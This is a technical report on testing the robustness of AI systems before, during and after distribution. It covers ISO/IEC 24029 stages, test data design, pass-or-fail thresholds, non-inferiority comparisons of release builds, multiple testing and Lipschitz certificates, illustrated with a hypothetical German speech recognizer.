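# Testing the robustness of AI systems before and during distribution, and across their life cycle

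## What robustness is, and what changes when an AI system is handed to others

Robustness is how well an AI system maintains its performance when its inputs or conditions differ from normal. Engineers test for it because a system that does well on its developers' data can do badly in a noisy room, on a cheaper phone, or with people whose way of speaking is rare in that data. Testing continues throughout the system's life, from the first written requirements to shutdown.

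Distribution means handing a system to others, as a file, an app, a product or a hosted service. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The recipient (the "deployer" in EU law) is whoever receives it and puts it to use. The provider controls nearly everything about the system before distribution and much less afterwards.

### The basic terms, with one example

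Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests for neural networks that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated for comment in December 2025. ISO illustrates its terms with a hypothetical speech recognition system built for German as spoken in Germany.

The system's domain of use is the described range of inputs and conditions that its provider intends it for. Here that is German as spoken in Germany, but a usable description would also give ranges for properties such as loudness and microphone quality. ISO treats a domain as a set of bounded attributes, which can be numerical or non-numerical, and acknowledges that choosing them is often difficult.

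A perturbation is a specified change to an input or condition. Distant background voices, a poor microphone and a partly corrupted audio file are all perturbations inside the domain, because people in Germany do dictate in such circumstances. Rare words are also in the domain, and ISO mentions English technical terms that have become ordinary German but still look atypical compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

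Austrian German has its own words and pronunciations, and this system was not built for it, so it lies outside the domain. (ISO's term is "out-of-distribution", where "distribution" is meant in the statistical sense, not in the sense of handing a system over.) Testing the system on Austrian speakers lets a prospective user in Vienna know what to expect, though it does not make the system a product for Austria.

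Austrian speech is also a case of data shift, a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. Data shift can also occur when only the mix of speakers changes. ISO describes a domain with equal numbers of men and women, and then a use in which 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system gets 5% of words wrong for men and 9% for women. The error is 7% on the balanced mix, 5.8% with 80% men and 8.2% with 80% women, although the model and the individual voices are the same. One clause of the draft counts a changed mix as outside the domain, but another lists robustness to changed data distributions under the in-domain heading. For a tester, recording which mix the test used matters more than which label applies.

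An adversarial input is chosen to make the system fail. For example, an attacker might add a faint sound to a recording, computed so that the transcript comes out wrong but a listener notices nothing. Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, distinguish this from both ordinary testing and data shift. Ordinary testing averages results over a set of samples, while an adversarial test looks for the worst case among all the changes an imagined attacker could plausibly make. Data shift brings unfamiliar samples, which need not be the worst ones. A good result with random café noise is therefore weak evidence about attacks, because random noise will almost never match the pattern an attacker would compute.

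What "keeping performance" means depends on the output. For a transcript, the natural requirement is that the words stay the same under noise, which ISO calls stability. That would be too strict for a system that outputs a quantity, so a tester instead limits how far the output may move, which ISO calls sensitivity. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose doses may vary but must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Robustness can also come from the organization around a system. If the speech recognizer hands very noisy recordings to a human typist, testers need to measure how reliably it detects those recordings.

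### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. Suppose the German system is required to get at most 8% of words wrong with café noise at a given loudness. Verification would mean measuring that error rate, while validation might mean trying the system with the hospital doctors who will dictate into it. A system can pass verification and fail validation because every word counts equally toward the 8%, but the doctors care far more about drug names.

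Machine learning developers use "validation" to mean scoring a model repeatedly during training to tune the training itself. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of evidence for safety-critical systems, points out that this differs greatly from the software engineer's meaning, an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. The difference causes confusion in practice, because a statement that a model "passed validation" may mean very little, depending on which sense the writer had in mind.

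Definitions of verification also differ. AESIA describes verification as a step before validation that does not require running the program on real data. Ashmore and colleagues include both mathematical proof and tests on data kept apart from training. This report follows their usage, which is more practical for neural networks because many of the requirements for these systems are about behaviour on data.

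### What each stage asks of a robustness assessment

ISO/IEC 24029-3 was still a draft in the latest available records, so its wording and clause numbers may still change. ISO's committee list in June 2026 showed Parts 1 and 2 as published and Part 3 as under development. ISO's project page lists Part 3 at stage 40.60, which means voting on the draft has closed, and the Serbian standards institute's copy of the ISO record dates that stage to 28 April 2026. Part 2, published in August 2023 (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to establish robustness. The statistical methods in Part 3 cannot guarantee robustness, but they can cover many more conditions and find counterexamples.

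The draft divides a system's life into seven stages and adds a clause for systems that keep learning while in use. In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

At inception, the provider must write down the robustness objectives and how to measure them. ISO recommends starting with the domain of use and breaking it into conditions, which for dictation might be rooms, microphones, speakers and vocabulary. The provider should describe the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation and justify it. The provider should also set thresholds, the pass-or-fail limits fixed before the test, at this stage unless it prefers to wait for a baseline measurement during development.

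The design and development stage adds a description of the data, including its expected ranges, categories, gaps and noise. Evidence from the data also starts to shape the tests at this stage. For example, if early recordings show that people dictate while walking outdoors, developers add wind noise to the list of perturbations and set a separate threshold for it.

The main measurements take place during verification and validation, which ISO treats as a single stage. The tester measures the trained model as it stands in the developer's environment when training ends. The tester applies perturbations one at a time where possible, then in meaningful combinations, and compares the results with the threshold for each part of the domain. Combinations are needed because a system may cope with a poor microphone or background voices alone but fail when both are present. ISO also calls for test data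 that is independent of the training data in meaning, as far as is practical, so a new recording of a sentence from the training set would be a poor test.

In its clause on deployment, ISO notes that a provider may adapt a network to particular hardware. This can change the network's numerical precision or the software around it, which may affect its robustness. The provider should therefore use statistical tests to check that the adapted network still meets the earlier thresholds. The assessment must take account of changed arithmetic in each operation, where applicable, and of reordered calculations. Order can affect the result because computers round as they go. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1000 from left to right, but 1001 if the small numbers are added first. ISO only recommends the check, but sets a firm requirement for how to carry it out. That seems the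 wrong way round, because people will use the adapted network.

During operation, someone must regularly collect data representative of actual use and test the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. AESIA assigns measurement to the provider during design and development, and to the recipient once the system is in production. If the network keeps learning, each update needs testing on both the new data distribution and the previous one. Otherwise, performance could improve for Austrian speakers but worsen for German ones without anybody noticing. A re-evaluation, for instance at mid-life, repeats the original verification and validation and documents how both the network and its domain have changed. At retirement, ISO recommends a last assessment, mainly to help whoever designs the replacement.

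### An early account of failure at deployment

ISO's deployment clause is about changes to the program. An older paper, *Robustness* (2019), covers what the clause leaves out. Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, wrote it for discussion at a Geneva meeting of the AI for health focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It does not represent an agreed ITU position.

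Fraunhofer HHI divides the life cycle into four steps. Developers first choose a model, an environment (the training data) and requirements (what to optimize and how to score it). They then train the model until it meets the requirements, validate it on test data from the same data distribution, and deploy it. A deployed model can fail for two reasons. The environment may differ from the one in which the developers calibrated the model, as when an image classifier is given blurred pictures, or the requirements may have left out something people care about. The paper's example of the second is a system that treats people differently depending on whether they wear a hat, because nobody thought to rule that out.

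Validation in the third step may miss either problem because it uses the old environment and requirements. The institute therefore recommends safeguards at every step, including alarms during use that alert a human operator when an input looks unfamiliar. The institute also found the classical definition of robustness too narrow. The statistician Peter Huber had defined it as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions", but with deep learning, developers often do not know which assumptions are justified.

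However, the scheme assumes that the model stays fixed between validation and deployment, while the environment and the requirements can change. That was a reasonable simplification for a short paper on hospital systems, but it fails when a provider compresses a model to fit on a phone, or when a stranger downloads and retrains it.

### Four forms of distribution

How much changes depends on what the recipient gets. Someone who receives a weight file gets the model's learned numbers and runs them on software and hardware they choose. A provider could post the German speech model for anyone to download, and a company in Graz could then train it further on Austrian recordings.

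An app on a user's device also gives the recipient the model, but the provider chooses the model file and the software packaged with it. The user supplies the phone, with its processor and microphone, and may put off updates.

In a hosted service, the model stays on a server. The recipient sends in a recording and gets back a transcript without seeing the model. The operator can replace the model overnight with a better or worse one, and the recipient may have no direct way to tell.

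The last form is a product with AI built in, such as a dictation device or a car with voice control. Its maker chooses the microphone and chip as well as the model, so it can test the system under conditions close to those of actual use. Corrections can be harder to make, because they may require a software update to every unit or a visit to a workshop.

### Four things that distribution can change

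The first change is to the program that runs. Recipients get the release build, which is the exact combination of model file, number format, software, settings and safeguards. AESIA warns that compilers, the tools that translate code for a given chip, can rearrange operations or alter rounding, and it advises testing on hardware that exactly replicates the final memory, processor, precision and speed. This is possible for a maker of dictation devices but not for a provider of weight files, whose recipients choose the hardware. For systems that recipients install themselves, AESIA relies instead on stated minimum requirements. In its example of a system that ranks employees for promotion, slow hardware could delay a person's score and make them lose their place in the ranking. The provider therefore tests delay and processing capacity on the minimum hardware before any version counts as ready.

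Distribution also changes the conditions that the system meets, and here it matters that the two changes can compound each other. Write E(model, data) for the error rate, T for the trained model, B for the release build, D for the development data and U for the recipients' data. Then

E(B, U) − E(T, D) = [E(T, U) − E(T, D)] + [E(B, U) − E(T, U)]

The bracket containing only T is the performance lost to the new conditions. The bracket containing both B and T is the performance lost to the conversion, measured on the recipients' data. Providers find it more convenient to measure the conversion loss on their own data, but this can mislead them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trained model gets 6% of words wrong on German speech and 12% on Austrian speech, and the release build gets 6.5% wrong on German speech. Adding the two losses, 6 points and 0.5 points, to the original 6%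 predicts that the build will get 12.5% wrong on Austrian speech. The true figure might be 15% if the compression discarded details that helped with unfamiliar accents, and only a test of the build on Austrian speech would reveal this.

Distribution also changes who can alter or attack the system. Chen and Das contrast a model whose structure and weights are open to the user with a service or closed program that returns only its answers. Open access lets both testers and attackers examine the whole system. A closed interface reveals less, but attackers can still build adversarial inputs by repeatedly changing an input and watching the answers. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, whereas users of a hosted service can normally do so only if the operator lets them.

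Distribution also changes how easily the provider can correct a fault. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, one of the OECD's intergovernmental AI principles, calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. The operator of a hosted service can do this for every user at once. An app's provider depends on users installing the update. If users have downloaded the weights, the provider can publish a better version and a warning, but the old copies will still work.

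These changes make a check at distribution a different exercise from verification during development, even where both use the same measurements.

| | Verifying the trained model | Checking at distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model in the developer's environment | The release build, plus likely alterations where recipients can make them |
| Data | Test data from the described domain of use | Data from recipients' places, equipment and users, plus attacks suited to their access |
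| Tester | The provider's team, usually with full access | The provider, together with recipients or outsiders who may see only outputs |
| Consequence of an error | Another round of development | Harm to recipients and the people they serve, possibly in many places at once |

The row on testers involves a trade-off, because neither the provider nor, say, a clinic in Graz can do the whole check alone. The provider's team can look inside the model but has to guess at conditions in the clinic. The clinic knows its own speakers and microphones but may not be able to tell whether a bad transcript comes from the accent, the compression or a model that the host swapped last week.

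How strict a check should be also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the process Ashmore and colleagues describe, a trained model that fails verification goes back for more data or more training, and the developer loses time. A fault missed at distribution reaches people who had no part in the testing. It may last until the operator notices and repairs it in a hosted service, but in a weight file it lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. This is a reason to test most thoroughly before releases that are difficult to undo.

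## Setting robustness thresholds that can be tested again at every stage

A requirement that a dictation system be "robust to café noise" is too vague to test. A tester needs to know how loud the noise is, which recordings to mix it into, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. If the provider specifies these before the first test, others can repeat the test later on the release build, on a clinic's own recordings or on the live service, and hold the results to the same limit.

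AESIA describes six steps for testing robustness. The provider first sets its robustness objectives and metrics, then plans experiments, which may use statistics, mathematical proof, trial runs or a mixture. Third, it runs the experiments and records the data and outputs. Fourth, it compares the results with the chosen metrics. Fifth, it interprets the results across all the experiments and over time, because a single figure can mislead. Finally, it decides whether the system is robust enough. If not, it returns to whichever step can fix the problem and repeats the cycle until the system meets the objectives.

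The agency illustrates the steps with the employee promotion system mentioned earlier. For each property it cares about, such as stability, the design team sets a threshold and prepares test data that it never uses in training. It also stores every experiment in its version control system, alongside the version of the model tested. This takes little effort and lets somebody repeat the test two years later.

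The sixth step in AESIA's guide lets a provider respond to a failed result by changing the objectives, the metrics or the experiments, as well as the system. This step needs more care than the guide gives it. Changing the system is ordinary engineering, but if a provider keeps adjusting the objective until the system meets it, the passing result doesn't show that the system is robust.

### Measures that give a pass or a fail

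ISO's draft contains three measures with a pass-or-fail threshold. The simplest is the performance drop, which is the difference between a system's scores under normal and abnormal conditions. If a dictation system gets 5% of words wrong in a quiet room and 7.5% wrong in a café, the drop is 2.5 points, and it passes a limit of 3. But a bad system can also have a small drop. One that gets 20% wrong in the quiet room and 21% in the café has a drop of only 1 point, so it would pass despite making far more errors. A provider should therefore also set a ceiling on the error rate in the café.

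A second measure is the share of perturbation tests that the system fails. Each test makes a known change to an input and checks whether the output responds as specified. The draft takes its examples from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. A tester might swap neighbouring characters to imitate typos, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check that the output stays the same. If the system rates how positive a text is, the tester might add a cheerful phrase and check that the positive rating does not fall by more than a set amount. These tests compare one output with another, so nobody has to supply the right answers, but a system can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice.

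The third measure is the probability of violating a property. The tester defines a range of possible changes, samples from it at random and estimates how often a sample violates the property. The system passes if the estimate is below a critical probability. When failures are very rare, plain sampling takes too long, so the draft points to multi-level splitting. The tester first looks for changes that bring the model part of the way to a failure, then samples around those for changes that bring it closer, and so on. If each of three stages succeeds once in 100 samples, the estimated failure probability is one in a million, and the tester needs hundreds of samples per stage instead of many millions overall.

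Under the same heading, the draft lists measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when the tester switches off random parts of the network. These seem less suitable for a pass mark, since a model can give wrong answers consistently and with high confidence.

For all three measures, ISO requires the provider to base the threshold on the task, the use and existing knowledge, but the draft does not prescribe a figure.

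The draft includes two other methods only as ways to compare models. The first estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision. It samples how steeply the output changes near the input, then uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope. The second measures the curvature of the surface formed by the model's outputs, on the theory that a model with a flatter surface reacts less to changes in the input. ISO recommends against using either method alone as an absolute assessment. It gives little explanation, but one reason is that nobody knows what amount of curvature corresponds to one wrong drug name in a thousand dictations. A hospital therefore cannot use curvature to decide whether a model is good enough, though a developer can use it to choose between two candidates.

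### Choosing the test data

A threshold test is only as repeatable as the data it uses. ISO distinguishes three types of data set, illustrated below with café noise.

To make transformed data, the tester uses a computer to mix noise into ordinary recordings. This is cheap, sets the loudness of the noise exactly, and lets anyone with the same files repeat the process. But it can miss other effects of a noisy setting. For example, people raise their voices in a noisy room, and adding noise to a recording made in a quiet office does not reproduce that change.

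In a matched pair, the same doctor reads the same text in a quiet room and in a café. The two recordings should differ only in the property under test, so the tester can attribute a difference in the transcripts to the café. Collecting these pairs takes a lot of work, although testers can sometimes find them in an existing archive.

The remaining option is to use two separate sets, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and come from different sources. A provider could use its archive of office dictations and another company's archive of café dictations. These recordings are real and easy to get. But if the café speakers are mostly young, the comparison mixes the effects of noise and age. The draft requires the tested property to be the main difference between the sets, and the normal set must represent the domain of use. Separate sets are suitable for measuring the performance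 drop, and matched pairs for testing a response directly.

Whoever designs a perturbation must also check that it leaves the right answer unchanged. AESIA's example is a system that flags false police reports. The tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports and makes copies, replacing 5% of the words with random Spanish ones. The classification should stay the same. But in a 200-word report, that means ten replacements, and one of them may remove the word "no" from a key sentence, in which case a changed classification could be correct. Somebody should read a sample of the altered reports before the team counts failures.

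### How many tests a threshold needs

Suppose the provider requires that café noise spoil a drug name in fewer than 1% of dictations, and a test of 300 dictations produces no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

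For n = 300 this gives 0.99%, just inside the requirement. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The bound is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, including within age and gender subgroups. Subgroups matter for AI too. If only 30 of the 300 dictations came from speakers with a Bavarian accent, the bound for those speakers is about 10%.

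Whether a test finds no failures also depends on how hard the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. For example, a tester who compares transcripts using software that ignores spelling variants may miss drug names that differ by one letter.

The zero-failure rule often rejects good systems. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. The provider can reduce this risk by choosing a larger test that allows some failures, such as 473 dictations with at most one failure, which supports the same 1% bound. It has to choose the test beforehand, because adding 173 dictations after seeing one failure in the first 300 would give the system a second chance to pass.

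All of these figures assume that test results are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 300 dictations come from 30 doctors who recorded ten each. In the worst case, the system fails on either all ten of a doctor's dictations or none of them. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and no failures among 30 gives a bound of 9.5%. The same problem arises with 50 altered copies of one police report. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compares 500 pairs of runs on only 100 tasks. It acknowledges that its statistical test wrongly treats the pairs as independent, so it also counts how many tasks gained and lost.

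A bound also applies only to the population from which the tests were drawn. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider range of similar questions. The second has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence for the wider range remains inconclusive. A provider deciding on a release nearly always needs the second kind of accuracy, since recipients will dictate sentences that were not in the test.

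### Why random tests give no bound against an attacker

The bound applies to how often a randomly chosen change makes the system fail, but an attacker does not choose at random. Suppose a recording has a million permitted changes, ten of which make the system write down the wrong drug. A tester who tries 300 changes at random has a 99.7% chance of finding none of the ten. The resulting bound of 1% is correct, since the true rate is 0.001%. But an attacker who searches for one of the ten and finds it can make the system fail every time.

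ISO measures this separately. The tester sets a maximum size for the change, uses an attack program to search for the worst change within that size for each input, and counts the inputs on which the attack succeeds. The programs named in the draft use the model's gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the error. Later stages can retest a threshold based on this count if the record also specifies the attack, its settings and the number of attempts. However, a better attack may succeed on more inputs. Showing that no change up to a given size can succeed on a given input requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate. The next section explains the limits of these proofs.

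### Comparing the release build with the trained model

After verification, the tester often wants to know whether the system has got worse. Suppose the provider runs the trained model and the release build on the same 2,000 dictations with café noise, and counts a dictation as a failure if any drug name is transcribed wrongly. The trained model fails on 80 and the build on 104. These totals don't show how many dictations both versions failed on.

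| | Release build passes | Release build fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model passes | 1,880 | 40 |
| Trained model fails | 16 | 64 |

Only the 56 dictations on which the two disagree carry information about the change. To derive the interval, give each dictation a score of +1 if only the build fails, −1 if only the trained model fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the rise in the failure rate:

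(40 − 16) / 2,000 = 0.012, or 1.2 points

The variance of a score is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average of the squares is 56/2,000:

56 / 2,000 − 0.012² = 0.0279

Dividing by the number of dictations and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average:

√(0.0279 / 2,000) = 0.0037, or 0.37 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here means from 0.47 to 1.93 points.

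The provider can now apply its non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that it agreed in advance to accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses the usual rule that the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval must lie below the margin. Here the upper end is 1.93 points, so the build passes with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1 point. Failing means that the test has not established whether the loss is above or below 1 point, since the interval includes values on both sides.

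The whole interval lies above zero, so the build is also measurably worse than the trained model, but it can still be acceptable.

Running both versions on the same dictations made the comparison much more precise. If the provider had treated the two failure rates as coming from separate samples, the interval would have run from −0.1 to 2.5 points, and the build would also have failed the 2-point margin. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the same paired variance formula for large language models (LLMs). They estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

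The build only narrowly passes at 2 points, so the choice of interval matters. The calculation above uses a Wald interval, the simplest kind. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, a study of antibiotic trials, lists four alternatives that earlier work found more accurate for separate groups. For paired data, *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* cites a simulation in which a method by the statistician Toshiro Tango was among the best. Tango's method puts the upper limit in this example at 1.99 points, so the build still passes. But in a close case, a provider could sometimes change the verdict by choosing the method after the test, so the plan should name the method. If the dictations come from a small number of doctors, the plan should also specify a test for grouped data, such as the non-inferiority test in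 *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026).

### Choosing the margin

The trained model fails on 4% of dictations, so a 2-point margin lets failures rise by half. The observed rise of 1.2 points already means 30% more wrong drug names. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a handbook for engineers, recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, rather than on a round number. The hospital might base its margin on the number of wrong drug names its pharmacists can catch in a week.

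*Confidence Is Not a Promise* justifies its 2-point margin partly on the grounds that its test data could not reliably detect a smaller difference. It also advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. The advice seems sounder than the justification, because a test set that is too small for the margin patients need should be enlarged.

Small margins require many test cases, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates that with typical disagreement between a model and its compressed version, a test on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU needs 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. These figures give an 80% chance of passing if there is no true loss, and they use a slightly more lenient 90% interval. Any true loss raises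 the number needed. If the build's true loss is 1.2 points, it would have only about a 57% chance of passing a fresh test on 2,000 dictations with a 2-point margin, and the provider would need about 3,400 dictations for an 80% chance.

It also helps to run the same model twice before choosing a margin. Kübler and colleagues repeated a test of more than 25,000 questions on an unchanged model, and then varied only the serving software or the hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong, although overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 percentage points. In the dictation example, 2.8% of cases also switched, which alone would not show a loss. The evidence of a loss is that 40 cases switched from right to wrong and only 16 from wrong to right.

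The baseline also needs to stay the same across versions. If each version only has to come within 2 points of the version before it, the model can lose 10 points over five updates without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original trained model prevents this, as does an absolute ceiling on the failure rate.

### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

Kübler and colleagues built their test to detect losses in accuracy. It starts by assuming that the two models are equally accurate and raises an alarm if too many of their disagreements favour one model. This is a good way to find bugs in new software, and the test detected losses as small as 0.3 points. But releasing a system whenever there is no alarm is a seriously flawed rule, because a small or noisy test raises few alarms, and a provider could therefore get a bad build released by testing it less.

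*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how often two rules would release an update that lowers a score by 0.20, when the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error of the test is 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the test detects excessive harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority rule. If an update fails, the paper's procedure keeps the existing model in service, so the provider never has to release an update without enough evidence.

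The non-inferiority rule can block improvements. In experiments on a public data set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the old model in every run, even where average accuracy had improved, because the tests were too small to certify anything. Missing some improvements is acceptable for a drug-name recognizer, but it may not be for a photo filter, whose provider could reasonably choose a wider margin.

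### Thresholds set after the result

Testers who choose a limit after the test will tend to set it just beyond the measured value. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the number given in the other six was always the measured score.

Singh's own audit shows how easily this happens. The written plan set a margin of 2 points but allowed Singh to use a claim's own margin if it stated one. Singh first applied that exception, which raised the number of claims with too small a test from one to five, later corrected to four. But no claim had stated a margin, and Singh had used the measured losses instead. After ten days Singh withdrew the published count and went back to 2 points, which left one claim with too small a test out of the 11 that reported enough to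 assess. Readers can follow these changes because the plan was dated and every amendment was public.

ISO allows a provider to measure a baseline before setting a threshold. The provider should measure that baseline on development data and write the threshold down before anyone opens the final test set.

### Test sets that developers gradually learn

Each time a team changes the model in response to test results, some information about the test set passes into the model. After enough rounds, the score reflects the team's familiarity with those 2,000 dictations. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test data, because choosing the best of many candidates by test score is enough to cause it.

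Zhang and colleagues simulated a library of 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When the procedure tested every candidate on the same data and could release any that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the 100 candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%. Another valid approach is to rank the candidates on development data, test them in that order and stop at the first failure.

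The return loop in AESIA's sixth step therefore needs two sets of data. Developers can use one as often as they like while improving the system. The other stays sealed until the test that decides whether the system passes. If the system fails that test, the next attempt needs fresh data or a plan for repeated testing that the provider wrote beforehand. Some providers may prefer to have an outsider hold the sealed set. NIST (2026) has begun a voluntary programme that evaluates models on hidden data in a closed environment, partly to prevent test data from leaking into training.

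### Many tests at once

A thorough test plan might cover 20 conditions, such as different rooms, microphones and accents. Suppose the system's performance has not dropped in any of them, and the test for each condition has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Investigating false alarms wastes time, and a team that has learned to expect them may dismiss a real one.

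The standard remedy is to limit the chance of raising even one false alarm across the whole set of tests, which *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) calls the familywise error rate. Bonferroni's method, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 may raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. This keeps the overall chance from exceeding 5%, even if the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real losses. It applies the strictest limit to the strongest result, relaxes the limit for each next strongest result, and stops at the first one that falls short.

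This correction can do harm in a release decision because it makes alarms rarer, which makes a bad system easier to release under a rule of "release unless there is an alarm". In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one part of the test domain had a loss just over the tolerance. The corrected alarm rule released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials when that was the only part, and in 99.7% when it was one of 32.

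A non-inferiority rule that requires a pass in every condition needs no correction for multiple testing. A system with an unacceptable loss in, say, Bavarian speech can be released only if the Bavarian test wrongly passes it, and the provider has already limited the chance of that to 5% or less. The tests for other conditions can only make release less likely, but they do so for sound systems too. A sound system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all, so each condition needs enough data to make a wrongful failure much rarer than one in 20. Correction is still necessary when the provider has several builds and will release any that passes.

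### Keeping the test repeatable

Later testers need to know the conditions behind a threshold as well as its value. AESIA asks providers to document the minimum acceptable value of each metric, the permitted ranges of settings and inputs, and how to obtain and interpret the measurements. If the hardware differs between development and use, the provider should set separate conditions for each environment. Otherwise, a later tester cannot tell whether a slower or less accurate result means the system fails the original requirement or is due to a less powerful processor.

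The testing software may not last as long as the system it tests. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 such tools on GitHub and counted only five as active in January 2026, meaning that someone had changed the code in the previous 180 days. The estimated median time before a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a well-known adversarial testing library with more than 6,400 GitHub stars. An inactive tool may still work, but it may not run with newer machine learning software or include recent attacks. A hospital can easily use a dictation system for longer than 3.4 years, so the provider should record the exact version of each testing tool and keep a working copy of it and the software it depends on.

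## What verifying the trained model proves, and where the proof stops

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer on a given input. It is the strongest evidence a provider can collect about a trained model during development, but the claim it proves is narrow and usually applies to an idealized version of the program.

The formal methods part of ISO/IEC's robustness series (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes three steps. The tester writes a mathematical model of everything the system can do, states the requirement in the same terms, and runs a formal method to check whether the system meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

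### The property and the Lipschitz check

A classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest one. Let x be an input and ε the largest permitted change. The model is robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the top answer for x′ is the same as for x

‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. A common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A picture of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.3 then allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or every pixel by about 0.011, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

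The Lipschitz check is a quick way to prove this property. It needs a sensitivity L for each rival answer, which is the most that the top answer's lead over that rival can change per unit of change in the input. The model is robust at x if, for every rival,

lead > L × ε

In an invented example, a voice-controlled medicine cabinet recognizes three drug names and scores them 4.1, 2.6 and 0.9 for one recording. The top answer leads by 1.5 and 3.2, and the sensitivities of those leads are 4 and 5. With ε = 0.3, the leads can shrink by at most 1.2 and 1.5, so the top answer stays on top and the recording gets a certificate. With ε = 0.4, the first lead could shrink by 1.6, which is more than 1.5, so the check fails. The result is then inconclusive, because a harmful change may or may not exist.

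The certifier calculates L from the model's weights. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in that input. If two layers stretch a change by at most 2 and 1.25, and the last step shifts the lead by at most 1.6 times the size of the change that reaches it, then L is 2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 4. This L is usually higher than it needs to be, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. The check therefore rejects some robust inputs, but in exact arithmetic it never certifies a fragile one.

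A verifier is sound if it never certifies a fragile input, and complete if it certifies every robust one. Some verifiers are designed to be both, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. The Lipschitz check gives up completeness for speed and takes milliseconds per input.

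A certified answer can also be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports certificates for 46.1% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a model that was not very accurate. Only 36.0% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, so for about one image in ten, the proof guaranteed that a wrong answer would stay the same. Providers should therefore report the share that is both certified and correct, which researchers call verified robust accuracy.

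### What attack searches leave open

An attack search that finds nothing may have missed an attack that exists. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that such a search is complete but not sound, meaning that it never rejects a robust system but can pass a fragile one. Even completeness holds only if the search runs on the implementation that people will use.

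In Murray's CIFAR-10 results, using both methods still left 20.5% of the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample at the standard ε of 0.141. Certificates covered 46.1% of the images, and attacks changed the answer on 33.4%. One attack program succeeded on 3,148 of the 10,000 images, and a second succeeded on all of those and 194 more.

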